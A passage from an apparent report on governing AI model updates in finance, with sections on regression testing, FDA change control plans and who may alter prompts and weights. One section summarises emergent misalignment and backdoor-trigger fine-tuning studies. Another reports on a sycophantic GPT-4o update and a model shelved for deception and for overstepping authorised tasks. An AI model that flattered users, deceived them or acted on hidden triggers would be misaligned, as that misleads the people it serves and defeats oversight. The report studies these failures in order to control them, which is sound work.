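Retesting weakens the evidence further. Suppose the data team produces ten candidate versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, and submits them one by one until one gets all 300 invoices right. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The approver needs to know how many versions failed before one passed, and the data team shouldn't see the test invoices in advance.

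*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of valuable test cases, including ones that caused failures before. The company would run them automatically whenever the model, prompt template or retrieval method changes, or when it makes a major update to the documents. This is a good way to keep old mistakes from coming back, but it won't reliably estimate the error rate, because nobody chose the cases at random and the team will gradually tune the system to pass them. To estimate that rate, the company also needs to test the system on fresh invoices.

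### Better on average, worse on some invoices

Suppose the company does a much larger test. On 10,000 past invoices with known answers, the old version made 500 errors and the new one makes 450. That looks like an easy approval. But the new version could have corrected 300 of the old errors and introduced 250 new ones:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,250 | 250 |
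| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 |

Researchers call the 250 cases negative flips. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which invoices they are. In the freight exercise, for example, total errors fell but errors on equipment rose.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 test items covering specialist knowledge, difficult mathematics and exact instructions. They kept every other setting the same, as a company would if it changed only the model's name in its software. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each model every question 50 times. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points.

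Every comparison contained both kinds of change. Four of the nine show the pattern:

| Upgrade and task | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

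In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of items got reliably worse. Chance doesn't explain this, because the apparent changes disappeared when Xu and Wu shuffled the labels showing which model gave which answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times.

These percentages are probably too high for routine invoices. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, since an item that every model always gets right can't show a change. Most invoices are easy, but one that could be classed as either repairs or equipment is more like the test items, and the company worries about invoices of that kind.

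Some of the decline was only in formatting. On the instruction tests, scores fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but 0.04 points under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person reading the answer might not care about these differences, but software that expects an account number may reject an entry that gives the number in a sentence. The manufacturer should therefore mark its tests as strictly as its ledger system checks the answers.

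*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar problems in a small manual test of several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version returned code in JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data.

Changes to the prompt have the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks which cases each revision of a prompt fixes and which it breaks, and warns that the two can nearly cancel out in the average. Adding a category is risky too. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that when developers add classes to an image classifier, the gaps between neighboring classes shrink, and the classifier can mislabel pictures it used to label correctly. The manufacturer might see similar errors if it opened a new account for leased machines and retrained the model to use it.

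### Finding the invoices that changed

A company can compare two versions of a model by their answers, even though it can't interpret the difference between their weights. It runs both versions on the same 10,000 invoices and picks out those they assign to different accounts. In the example above, there would be at least 550, and up to 750 if the versions also disagree on the 200 that both get wrong. An accountant could read 750 invoices in about 25 hours, and wouldn't need to know the right answer for the other 9,250.

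Testing a model's new version against the old one is the closest thing to Excel's Compare Files, and companies should probably do it for any model that posts to the ledger. COSO gives a similar example, in which a company retrains an expense-monitoring model if its accuracy measures fall below a set level. People then test the old and new versions side by side, and both the control's owner and the reviewers sign before the new one goes live.

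The list covers only the invoices the company ran. It also leaves out any mistake that both versions make in the same way, although the update did not introduce those mistakes.

Models' answers vary randomly, so comparing one answer from each model can miss reliable declines and show changes that aren't reliable. In Xu and Wu's data, an item got reliably worse in 202 cases. When only one answer from each model was compared, 87 of these appeared as a change from right to wrong, and most of the rest looked unchanged. Of the 175 changes from right to wrong found this way, only half were reliable declines. To deal with this, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a method from clinical psychology for telling whether a patient has really changed. The method divides the change in a score by the error expected from repeated measurement. It would be sensible for the manufacturer to run large or ambiguous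 invoices several times and the rest once.

Testing would take less work if testers could predict which answers an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this with small open models, using measures such as the new model's confidence and how much its probabilities differed from the old model's. In one of their examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

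No measure worked best for every task or update. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions, which is mildly encouraging for the manufacturer because choosing from a list of accounts is a form of multiple choice. Sheng and Lu also outline a system that sends risky cases back to the old model. But their measures require access to a model's internal numbers, which a company using a vendor's closed model usually doesn't have.

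Restoring the old version can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one method, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A company that reverses an update after several months should run the comparison again, because staff may by then rely on what the update fixed.

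### Narrow training with wide effects

The tests described so far depend on the company knowing what to test. It would test an invoice model on invoices, for example, but experiments on fine-tuning suggest that such tests can be too narrow.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example recommending that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

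Training models on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training them on the same insecure code when the user said it was for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the result. It seems to matter that the assistant was quietly harming the person it was supposed to help.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when that phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. A tester who didn't know the phrase would very likely have approved it.

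Other researchers have found the same effect with different data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found it in reasoning models trained by rewarding bad answers. They largely reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples.

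I would not conclude that retraining an invoice model on freight charges will make it malicious.

The effect seems to require harmful training data, and correctly labeled invoices are more like the secure code, which did not produce it. A model that can only return an account and a confidence score also has few ways to do harm. The risk is greater if the same model answers employees' questions or drafts explanations for the auditor, or if somebody has deliberately miscoded the training invoices to overstate profit. In those cases the company should test more than invoice coding.

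Checking the training data helps but can't replace testing the model. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later.

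In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to approve the update. The standard test scores looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to support their concern, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

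Under Ferreira and Visser's procedure, a reviewer with that kind of doubt would decline to sign, and the update would go to an independent evaluator. The reviewer wouldn't need a number to justify refusing. This seems even more useful for models than for spreadsheets, because an experienced person may notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

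In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

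Output tests can stop a release, even when stopping it is expensive. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders can't see how many weaker warnings it has overruled. A finance department would at least want the update approved by someone other than the person who has to finish it by a deadline.

### Lowering a posting threshold

Some changes to an AI system are almost as easy to review as a change to a spreadsheet formula. COSO gives the example of a system that reconciles accounts. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the match breaks no policy, and it sends everything else to a person. To change the threshold, the company needs approval from several people and a record of the evidence. Afterwards it checks a sample of the results for accuracy and continues to monitor the model's behavior for changes.

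The manufacturer can apply this to the manager's request to lower the invoice model's cutoff from 0.90 to 0.80. Suppose 600 invoices a month score between those values, and the clerks who now review them correct 48. Even approvers who don't understand the model can see that the change would save the clerks 600 reviews a month and let about 48 errors a month into the ledger. They can also read the 48 corrected invoices to see how much money is involved.

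The later sampling has to draw from the invoices that nobody reviews any more. If the accountant checks 60 invoices at random from the month's 4,000, the chance of missing all 48 errors is about 48%. If the accountant takes the 60 from the 600 unreviewed invoices, the chance is below 1%.

This calculation is valid only while the model stays the same. After retraining, a score of 0.85 may mean something different, and the old corrections no longer show how many errors to expect. The company would have to revalidate the threshold each time it updates the model, even if the threshold itself has not changed.

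### Whether testing outputs is enough

Accountants may reply that they have always approved complex software this way. Nobody in the manufacturer's finance department has read the source code of its ledger system. When the supplier issues a new version, staff run test transactions, check the totals and sign off on it.

That is true, and it is a good reason not to reject AI models merely because nobody can read their weights. But the structure of ordinary software makes it easier to test. The supplier's programmers can read what they changed, so if they altered the currency module, they have grounds for testing it heavily and the payroll module lightly. And because the software follows rules, one test usually covers many transactions. A language model may give different answers for two invoices that look alike to an accountant, so a correct answer on the first is weaker evidence about the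 second.

A clerk may be a better comparison for an AI model than a spreadsheet is, because a company can't inspect a clerk's brain either. It trains a new clerk, checks the early work closely, and checks less as its confidence grows. Companies have relied on people this way for centuries, and their accounts are mostly sound.

A mistake spreads further through a model update than through a clerk. A clerk who misunderstands the equipment policy gets some invoices wrong, and a colleague may notice. A model update applies one misreading of the policy to all 4,000 invoices on the same morning. Clerks also tend to ask about an invoice that looks strange, whereas a model may code it with high confidence.

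The manufacturer could still treat the new version somewhat like a new clerk. For the first month, it could run both versions on every invoice, post only the old version's entries to the ledger, and have an accountant review the disagreements. In the second month, the new version could post invoices below $1,000 while the old one handled the rest. Even if the new version got 100 of those small invoices wrong, the misstatement would be less than $100,000. This trial would take two months, even though the data team may have trained the update in an afternoon, whereas the reviewer of the $7,500 formula could finish in a morning.

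## Approving a range of updates in advance

Suppose the data team wants to retrain the invoice model every Friday on the corrections clerks made during the week, so that it learns about new suppliers quickly. If an accountant spends 25 hours on each new version, reading the invoices it codes differently from the old one, 52 updates take 1,300 hours a year, or about two thirds of a full-time job. A two-month trial of each version is not feasible, because the team would train about eight more versions before the first trial ended.

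The company could retrain less often, but then it would leave mistakes it knows how to fix in place for months. It could also release the updates without approval, and with a weekly deadline it would probably do so. Or it could approve a range of updates once, along with the tests each one must pass.

### New data or new logic

Spreadsheet users avoid this problem by treating data and formulas differently. Every month a clerk pastes about 4,000 new invoices into the manufacturer's spreadsheet. Nobody signs off on them as a change, but someone reconciles their number and total with the purchasing records, which is PwC's input control. But a new formula has to go through change control. Ferreira and Visser make the same distinction, asking for a new review only after structural changes.

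The line between data and formulas is a little blurred even in a spreadsheet. The list of equipment makers is a column of names, so it looks like data, but the formula uses it for every invoice. Adding a supplier moves all of that supplier's purchases of $5,000 or more to the equipment account, so a careful company would put the list under change control. Reviewing a change is easy because anyone can see which supplier it affects.

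Retraining is like editing that list without being able to see which suppliers are affected. An invoice a clerk miscodes is one wrong row in the spreadsheet, but training the model on that invoice can change how it codes others, including future ones. Retraining should therefore be controlled like a formula change, even though the data team supplied only data. The training examples also need input checks.

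The procedure stays the same from week to week, including where the examples come from, how the team trains the model, and how it tests the result. The company can review that procedure once and then run new data through it, much as it does with a formula. But unlike a sound formula, a sound training procedure sometimes produces a bad result from good data, so the value of advance approval depends on how well its tests catch bad models.

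### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with AI in medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 162 days for AI devices authorized in 2024. A manufacturer that retrained its model weekly would produce 23 newer versions while the FDA reviewed one.

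In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another route, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another submission. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and isn't binding. It keeps the three-part structure of the FDA's December 2024 version, which gives the following details:

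- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also covers how often updates will come, whether software installs them automatically, and whether every device gets the same one.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks beforehand and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one, so small declines can't add up unnoticed.
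- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, and then of all the changes together.

If a version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This stops a team from retesting until a version passes by luck.

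In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples of what a plan covers, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still catches real emergencies about as well as the original did. A version that meets both conditions needs no new submission. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this, it has to apply again because the plan included no tests for prediction.

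A manufacturer can also fall outside its plan by making an allowed change with a method the plan doesn't cover. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are right, so that version also needs a new submission.

Manufacturers have started to use these plans. Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, received an update under one. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

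### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan, although researchers report different shares. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found plans for 28 of 168 devices for 2024 alone, or 16.7%.

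A third count adds to the disagreement. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, of which the FDA cleared 22 in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, yet Almarie and colleagues counted 15 in radiology for 2024 alone. The FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34, which may explain some of the difference between the counts.

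Low use doesn't necessarily mean the plans are a bad idea, since a company that doesn't intend to retrain its model has no need for one. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, notes that AI devices on the market generally stay locked after authorization.

The published descriptions of the plans are patchy. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that 72% of the plans had all four. In the radiology review, the documentation scored an average of five out of eight, and at least one device scored zero. None of the public summaries gave a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

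Both studies graded only public information, and the FDA may have seen much more. They also don't show whether updates made under a plan turn out well, which the manufacturer would most like to know.

### The European rule

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider foresaw. For a high-risk system that keeps learning after release, the provider must define these changes at the first conformity assessment and record them in the technical documentation.

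*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might write that it will retrain the tool on recent applications and keep its accuracy at an acceptable level. Nobody can yet be sure whether that is enough to satisfy the Act. The FDA would ask which data the provider will use, how accurate the tool must be, and which test will measure its accuracy.

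The FDA can refuse a vague plan, whereas under the AI Act the provider of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European exception could therefore cover almost any retraining, unless the authorities insist on detail once the duties apply. The FDA's guidance is the better example for a company writing its own plan.

### A plan for the invoice model

The manufacturer's controller would approve the plan for its invoice model in January, after the full validation, but no regulator would review it. This is a weakness, because the company can choose limits that its data team will find easy to meet. The limits should at least be in writing before anyone sees a result.

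The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New fine-tuned weights, at most once a week; no change to the base model, prompt, confidence cutoff, document store or list of accounts |
| Training data | The company's own invoices, and only those that a clerk coded or checked |
| Test set | 3,000 random invoices and 600 equipment invoices from last year, which an accountant keeps away from the data team |
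| Errors allowed | 105 on the random invoices and 18 on the equipment invoices |
| Newly broken cases allowed | 30 random invoices and 6 equipment invoices that the January version coded correctly |
| Confidence scores | Among test invoices scoring 0.90 or above, an error rate at most 0.5 points higher than in January |
| Changed answers | At most 120 of last month's 4,000 invoices move to another account |
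| Automatic rollback | The system restores the previous version if an accountant finds eight or more errors among 100 of the week's invoices |
| Full revalidation | Any change to the base model, prompt, accounts, data sources or accounting policy; two failed versions in a row; or twelve months since the last validation |

The January version makes 90 errors on the random invoices (3%) and 15 on the equipment invoices (2.5%), so the limits allow slightly more errors than it makes.

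The rule on training data prevents a feedback loop. The model posts most invoices without review, so training the next version on those entries would teach it the current version's mistakes.

With a fixed test set, an accountant has to establish the right answers only once, which takes 120 hours at two minutes per invoice. After that, a computer can mark every new version in minutes. A fixed set also makes the results depend less on chance. If the accountant drew 3,000 new invoices each week, an unchanged model would exceed 105 errors about 5% of the time, so it would fail two or three times a year. Its score should hardly move if the invoices stay the same.

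The rollback rule is cruder. It triggers when a weekly sample of 100 invoices contains eight or more errors. At the usual error rate of 3%, this will happen about 1% of the time, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the chance of a rollback in the first week is about 79%. If the rate only doubles to 6%, the chance is about 25%, so the rule may take weeks to catch the increase.

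Restoring the old version doesn't correct the ledger. The company would also have to run the old version on every invoice the bad one coded, about 900 a week, and read those the two versions coded differently.

### Three retraining runs

In February, the data team trains a version on the clerks' latest corrections. On the random invoices, it fixes 20 of the January version's errors and makes 14 new ones, leaving 84 errors. On the equipment invoices, it fixes four errors and makes three new ones, leaving 14. It assigns 52 of last month's invoices to a different account and meets the limit on confidence scores.

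This version passes. Before it goes live, an accountant spends a little over two hours reading the 17 newly broken test invoices and the 52 that moved. Nobody has to approve the version itself, because the controller has approved the plan. If every week were like this, the reading would take 120 hours a year instead of 1,300. Some of that saving comes from small updates, since a bigger one would move more invoices.

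In April the team adds the corrected freight invoices. The new version makes 60 errors on the random invoices, the fewest so far, but it miscodes 75 of the 600 equipment invoices, and the limit is 18. The system records the failure and the old version stays in use. Without the separate limit for equipment, the new version might well have been released, because only about 150 of the 3,000 random invoices are for equipment.

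In July the company raises the minimum for equipment from $5,000 to $7,500. The finance manager rewrites the prompt, and the team retrains the model on invoices coded under the new policy. The new version passes every test, but the test invoices all date from last year, when the minimum was $5,000, so a model that still applied the old minimum would pass too.

The July version is outside the plan whatever its score, as the ventilator software was when its manufacturer changed the standard for right answers. The accountant has to redate some test invoices and correct their answers. If nine of the 200 equipment invoices in a typical month fall between the old minimum and the new one, about 27 of the 600 test invoices need a new answer. The controller then approves the new version and a revised plan.

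### How a test set wears out

The more often a team uses the same test to choose between versions, the less reliable its scores become. Suppose each weekly version is equally likely to correct two errors on the random test invoices or add two, and is no better or worse on real invoices. The data team sees the scores, keeps the versions that improve them and builds on those. After a year it has kept about 26, and the errors on the test have fallen from 90 to 38. The measured error rate is now 1.3%, but the error rate on real invoices is still 3%.

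The test has become much easier to pass, though nobody has cheated. It now counts 52 too few errors, so a version with a real error rate of about 5% could stay within the limit of 105.

The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this if they reuse test data. The best way to do so is to tell the data team only whether a version passed. If versions with 88 and 92 errors both pass, the team can't tell which one scored better by luck. The team can use a separate set of invoices to find out what the model gets wrong.

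The accountant should also replace a quarter of the test set every three months, which takes 30 hours each time, and run the January version on the new invoices so that the comparison with the baseline stays valid. The limit on changed answers doesn't need this upkeep, because it is checked on last month's invoices, which are always new.

### Effects that nobody planned for

A plan covers only the changes its writers anticipated. This isn't much of a problem if all other changes go through ordinary approval, as the July version did, but it would be if the company read the plan loosely and allowed changes that only resembled the permitted ones.

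Planned changes with unplanned effects are harder to handle. The manufacturer of the hospital alarm planned to retrain its model and happened to notice that the new version could do something else, but it might not have noticed. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning also produced effects that an ordinary test of the trained task would have missed.

The invoice model is easier to monitor because it can only return an account and a score. If retraining has an unexpected effect, the model will probably assign some invoices to different accounts, and the limit on changed answers can catch this even if nobody predicted the cause. The limit could still miss changes to a kind of invoice that didn't occur last month, such as an annual insurance bill.

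Automatic approval also removes the reviewer who can refuse to sign. The accountant who reads the moved invoices should still be able to stop a release because of a suspicion, even if the version meets every limit.

### Models with more than one job

General-purpose models are the hardest case for advance approval. The FDA wants each change to be specific and testable, but no single test covers a model that answers any question. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess and monitor such devices. There is therefore little experience with these plans for the kind of model the manufacturer uses.

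The manufacturer can avoid some of this by approving a specific use of its language model instead of the model as a whole. A plan for coding invoices doesn't have to cover the other tasks the model can do. If the manufacturer also uses the model to match payments to bills, it can write a second plan with a separate test set.

At 120 hours for each test set, covering 30 uses would take 3,600 hours, so the company would probably write plans for only the few uses that could materially affect its accounts. For the rest, it could keep a person checking the output.

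Some uses don't suit a plan. Suppose the model also drafts explanations of unusual entries for the auditor. There is no single right draft, so the accountant can't prepare an answer key in January and have a computer mark every later version against it. Someone has to read new drafts after each update, which removes most of the saving. The company would do better to update that system two or three times a year and approve each version separately.

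## Who may change the model

Change control depends on access control. The plan for weekly retraining assumes that a version that fails its tests stays out of use, which is true only if the data team can't deploy it. Similarly, a reviewer's signature on the new $7,500 formula gives little assurance if the clerk can edit the approved file the next morning.

### Rights to a spreadsheet

A company usually sets the rights to create, read, update and delete for a whole folder, so that every file inside has the same rules.

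The manufacturer might use two folders for its invoice spreadsheet. The clerk who maintains the formula can edit files in a working folder but can only read the approved version, which is in a protected folder. After the reviewer signs, the controller copies the new version into the protected folder. The controller doesn't write formulas, so a fraudulent change would require the two to cooperate, or the controller to copy the clerk's file without checking it.

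Staff still have to paste in each month's invoices, so they can't use a read-only file. The controller can issue a monthly copy with the formula and cutoff locked and only the invoice rows editable.

A password needed to open the file can keep outsiders out, but one that only locks the cells mostly prevents accidents, because tools for removing it are easy to find. If people share either kind, nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a change. An IT administrator can also override every folder permission. The company can't really avoid that, but it can log what administrators do and have someone outside IT read the log.

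### Copies, and people with several jobs

Folder permissions don't protect copies saved outside the folder. Suppose a clerk saves a copy of the spreadsheet to a laptop, removes the lock to fix something, and emails the result to a colleague, who posts the total to the ledger. The approved file is unchanged, and an auditor who inspected the folder's permissions would find nothing wrong. The company also needs a control where totals enter the ledger. The simplest is to have the ledger system import only from the protected folder.

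The bigger difficulty is that permissions can separate duties only if different people hold them. Coster, Leon and colleagues (2011) observe in *Controls over Spreadsheets for Financial Reporting in Practice* that the person who commissioned a spreadsheet is often also its developer, user and reviewer. In their survey of US public companies, 23 of the 32 that answered had no documented procedure for setting users' access levels.

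The furniture retailer Design Within Reach had to disclose this sort of problem. Coster and colleagues quote its 2006 report of a material weakness, which stated that the company had no controls in place throughout the year to restrict spreadsheet access to appropriate staff and to prevent unauthorized changes to data or formulas.

Design Within Reach's control problems extended beyond spreadsheets. In the company's *Form 10-K* (2007), its annual report for 2006, the auditor wrote that some employees had incompatible responsibilities within every significant process affecting financial reporting. The company did not restrict or monitor access to its important financial systems.

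But the same auditor gave the 2006 financial statements a clean opinion, after taking the weaknesses into account when deciding how much to test.

A staff shortage was part of the explanation. At the end of 2005 the company had reported too few accounting and IT staff, and segregation of duties needs at least two people who understand the work. A smaller company can instead have a director read a list of all changes each month. This control is weaker because it finds a bad change only after it has been made, but one person can do it.

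### Seven places to alter an AI system

The invoice spreadsheet has one file to protect. Somebody who wants to change how the invoice model codes a purchase can do it in at least seven places, and different people usually control them:

| What someone can alter | Who usually holds the right | What a second approver would check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data team, or the vendor | That the test results belong to these exact weights |
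| Training data | Data team, and clerks through their corrections | Where each batch came from, and a sample of its labels |
| System prompt | Finance manager or developer | Each changed sentence against the accounting policy, and the invoices that move |
| Retrieval sources | The department that owns the documents | That the documents are final and current, and who else can add to the folder |
| Thresholds | Finance manager | How many entries, and how much money, would escape review |
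| Serving code | Engineers | The changed lines, especially any that add or remove text before the model reads it |
| Pointer to the live version | Engineers who run releases | That it names the approved version, and that the old one can be restored |

Some of these people don't think of themselves as editing a model and wouldn't appear on a list of people with access to its weights. A clerk who wrongly "corrects" 40 invoices changes the next version's training data. A purchasing assistant who adds a draft contract to the document store changes what the model reads that afternoon.

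The system prompt deserves the most scrutiny, because one sentence can change how a lot of money is recorded and almost anyone can write it. Suppose a manager whose bonus depends on profit adds an instruction to treat large repairs as equipment. If this reclassifies 50 invoices a month averaging $8,000, the company records $4.8 million of repairs as assets over the year. After $960,000 of depreciation, it overstates its profit by $3.84 million, or 9.6%. The manager could have done the same with a formula, but a company that locks its formulas may well leave its prompt in a text box that the whole department can edit.

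The pointer is the setting that determines which version of the model the live system loads. Anyone who can change it can put an untested version into use, whatever the other controls are, so it is a good place to restrict access. If only the controller can change the pointer, the data team can train as many versions as it likes without affecting the ledger. The restriction has to cover the prompt, thresholds and code as well as the weights, though, or people can change the approved version after it has gone live.

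### Two Sigma's model parameters

Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager, uses computer models to choose securities to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against the firm because staff could change the models' parameters outside the approval process. These parameters are numerical settings that a model's code uses, like the cutoff in the invoice spreadsheet.

Federal prosecutors and the SEC then brought parallel charges against Jian Wu, a former employee, on September 11, 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). They allege that Wu secretly manipulated the firm's investment models to collect millions of dollars in pay. Stempel (2025) reported for Reuters that Wu allegedly received $23.5 million while clients suffered $165 million of harm, and that the indictment covers wire fraud, securities fraud and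 money laundering. Wu was a fugitive when the charges were announced, and these remain allegations.

On these figures, clients lost about seven dollars for every dollar the employee received. Someone who profits from a model's apparent performance may be willing to do damage far greater than their own gain, so the person whose pay depends on the model shouldn't be able to change its live settings on their own.

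The case also shows that people can bypass a real approval process. Reviewers may approve a model's code carefully, but if the code reads its settings from somewhere that more people can edit than the code itself, they have approved only part of what runs. A spreadsheet has the same flaw when the formula is locked but the cell holding the cutoff is not.

A trading firm has strong reasons to protect its models and employs people who understand them. An ordinary finance department is unlikely to do better unless it deliberately looks for such gaps.

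### The Grok prompt edits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with the system prompt of its chatbot Grok three times in 2025. The company described two of these incidents as changes by employees who had not gone through the proper steps.

In February, users noticed that somebody had added an instruction to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompts.

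It isn't clear what control the employee got past. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. eWeek reported that Babuschkin said code reviewers had missed the change. If so, xAI already had a review, and instead of adding one it needs to find out how its reviewers missed a plainly worded sentence about the company's owner.

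The May incident was a clearer case of someone bypassing review. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement from the next day, in which the company called the modification unauthorized and said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

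xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or how. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new checks close the gap that this person used.

The second incident came only three months after the first had embarrassed the company. Review that depends on people choosing to submit their changes can work for years with cooperative staff, but it does little to stop someone in a hurry or with a motive. The live system should reject any prompt that a second person hasn't approved.

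### When the code can write the prompt

A lock on the prompt file might not have stopped the third failure, in July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI traced the replies to an update in upstream code, which runs before the model gets its input. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update brought old instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours.

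xAI did not describe this change as unauthorized. But anyone with the right to edit such code has, in practice, the right to edit the prompt. The manufacturer should therefore work out its access list backwards from the text the model finally receives, asking who can affect it by any route. A list of who can open the prompt file is too short.

Publishing the prompts didn't help much either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that one of the sentences xAI blamed for the July replies was missing from its published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, since someone updating the copy by hand can forget to upload a change.

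The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the prompts for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts cover its website and mobile apps, but leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

A manufacturer has no reason to publish its invoice prompt, but it can get the benefit of publication by having the live system send the full prompt and settings to the controller every night, with any differences from the approved version marked. Someone who bypassed the review would then have about a day before another person saw the change. In the example of the manager's bonus, a day of miscoded repairs comes to around $13,000, compared with $4.8 million over a year.

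### Separating those who configure from those who approve

COSO applies segregation of duties to AI by saying that people who can configure a system should not also approve or review its outputs. It also calls for each tool to have a named owner and a written chart of who is responsible for its prompts, retrieval data and transformation rules.

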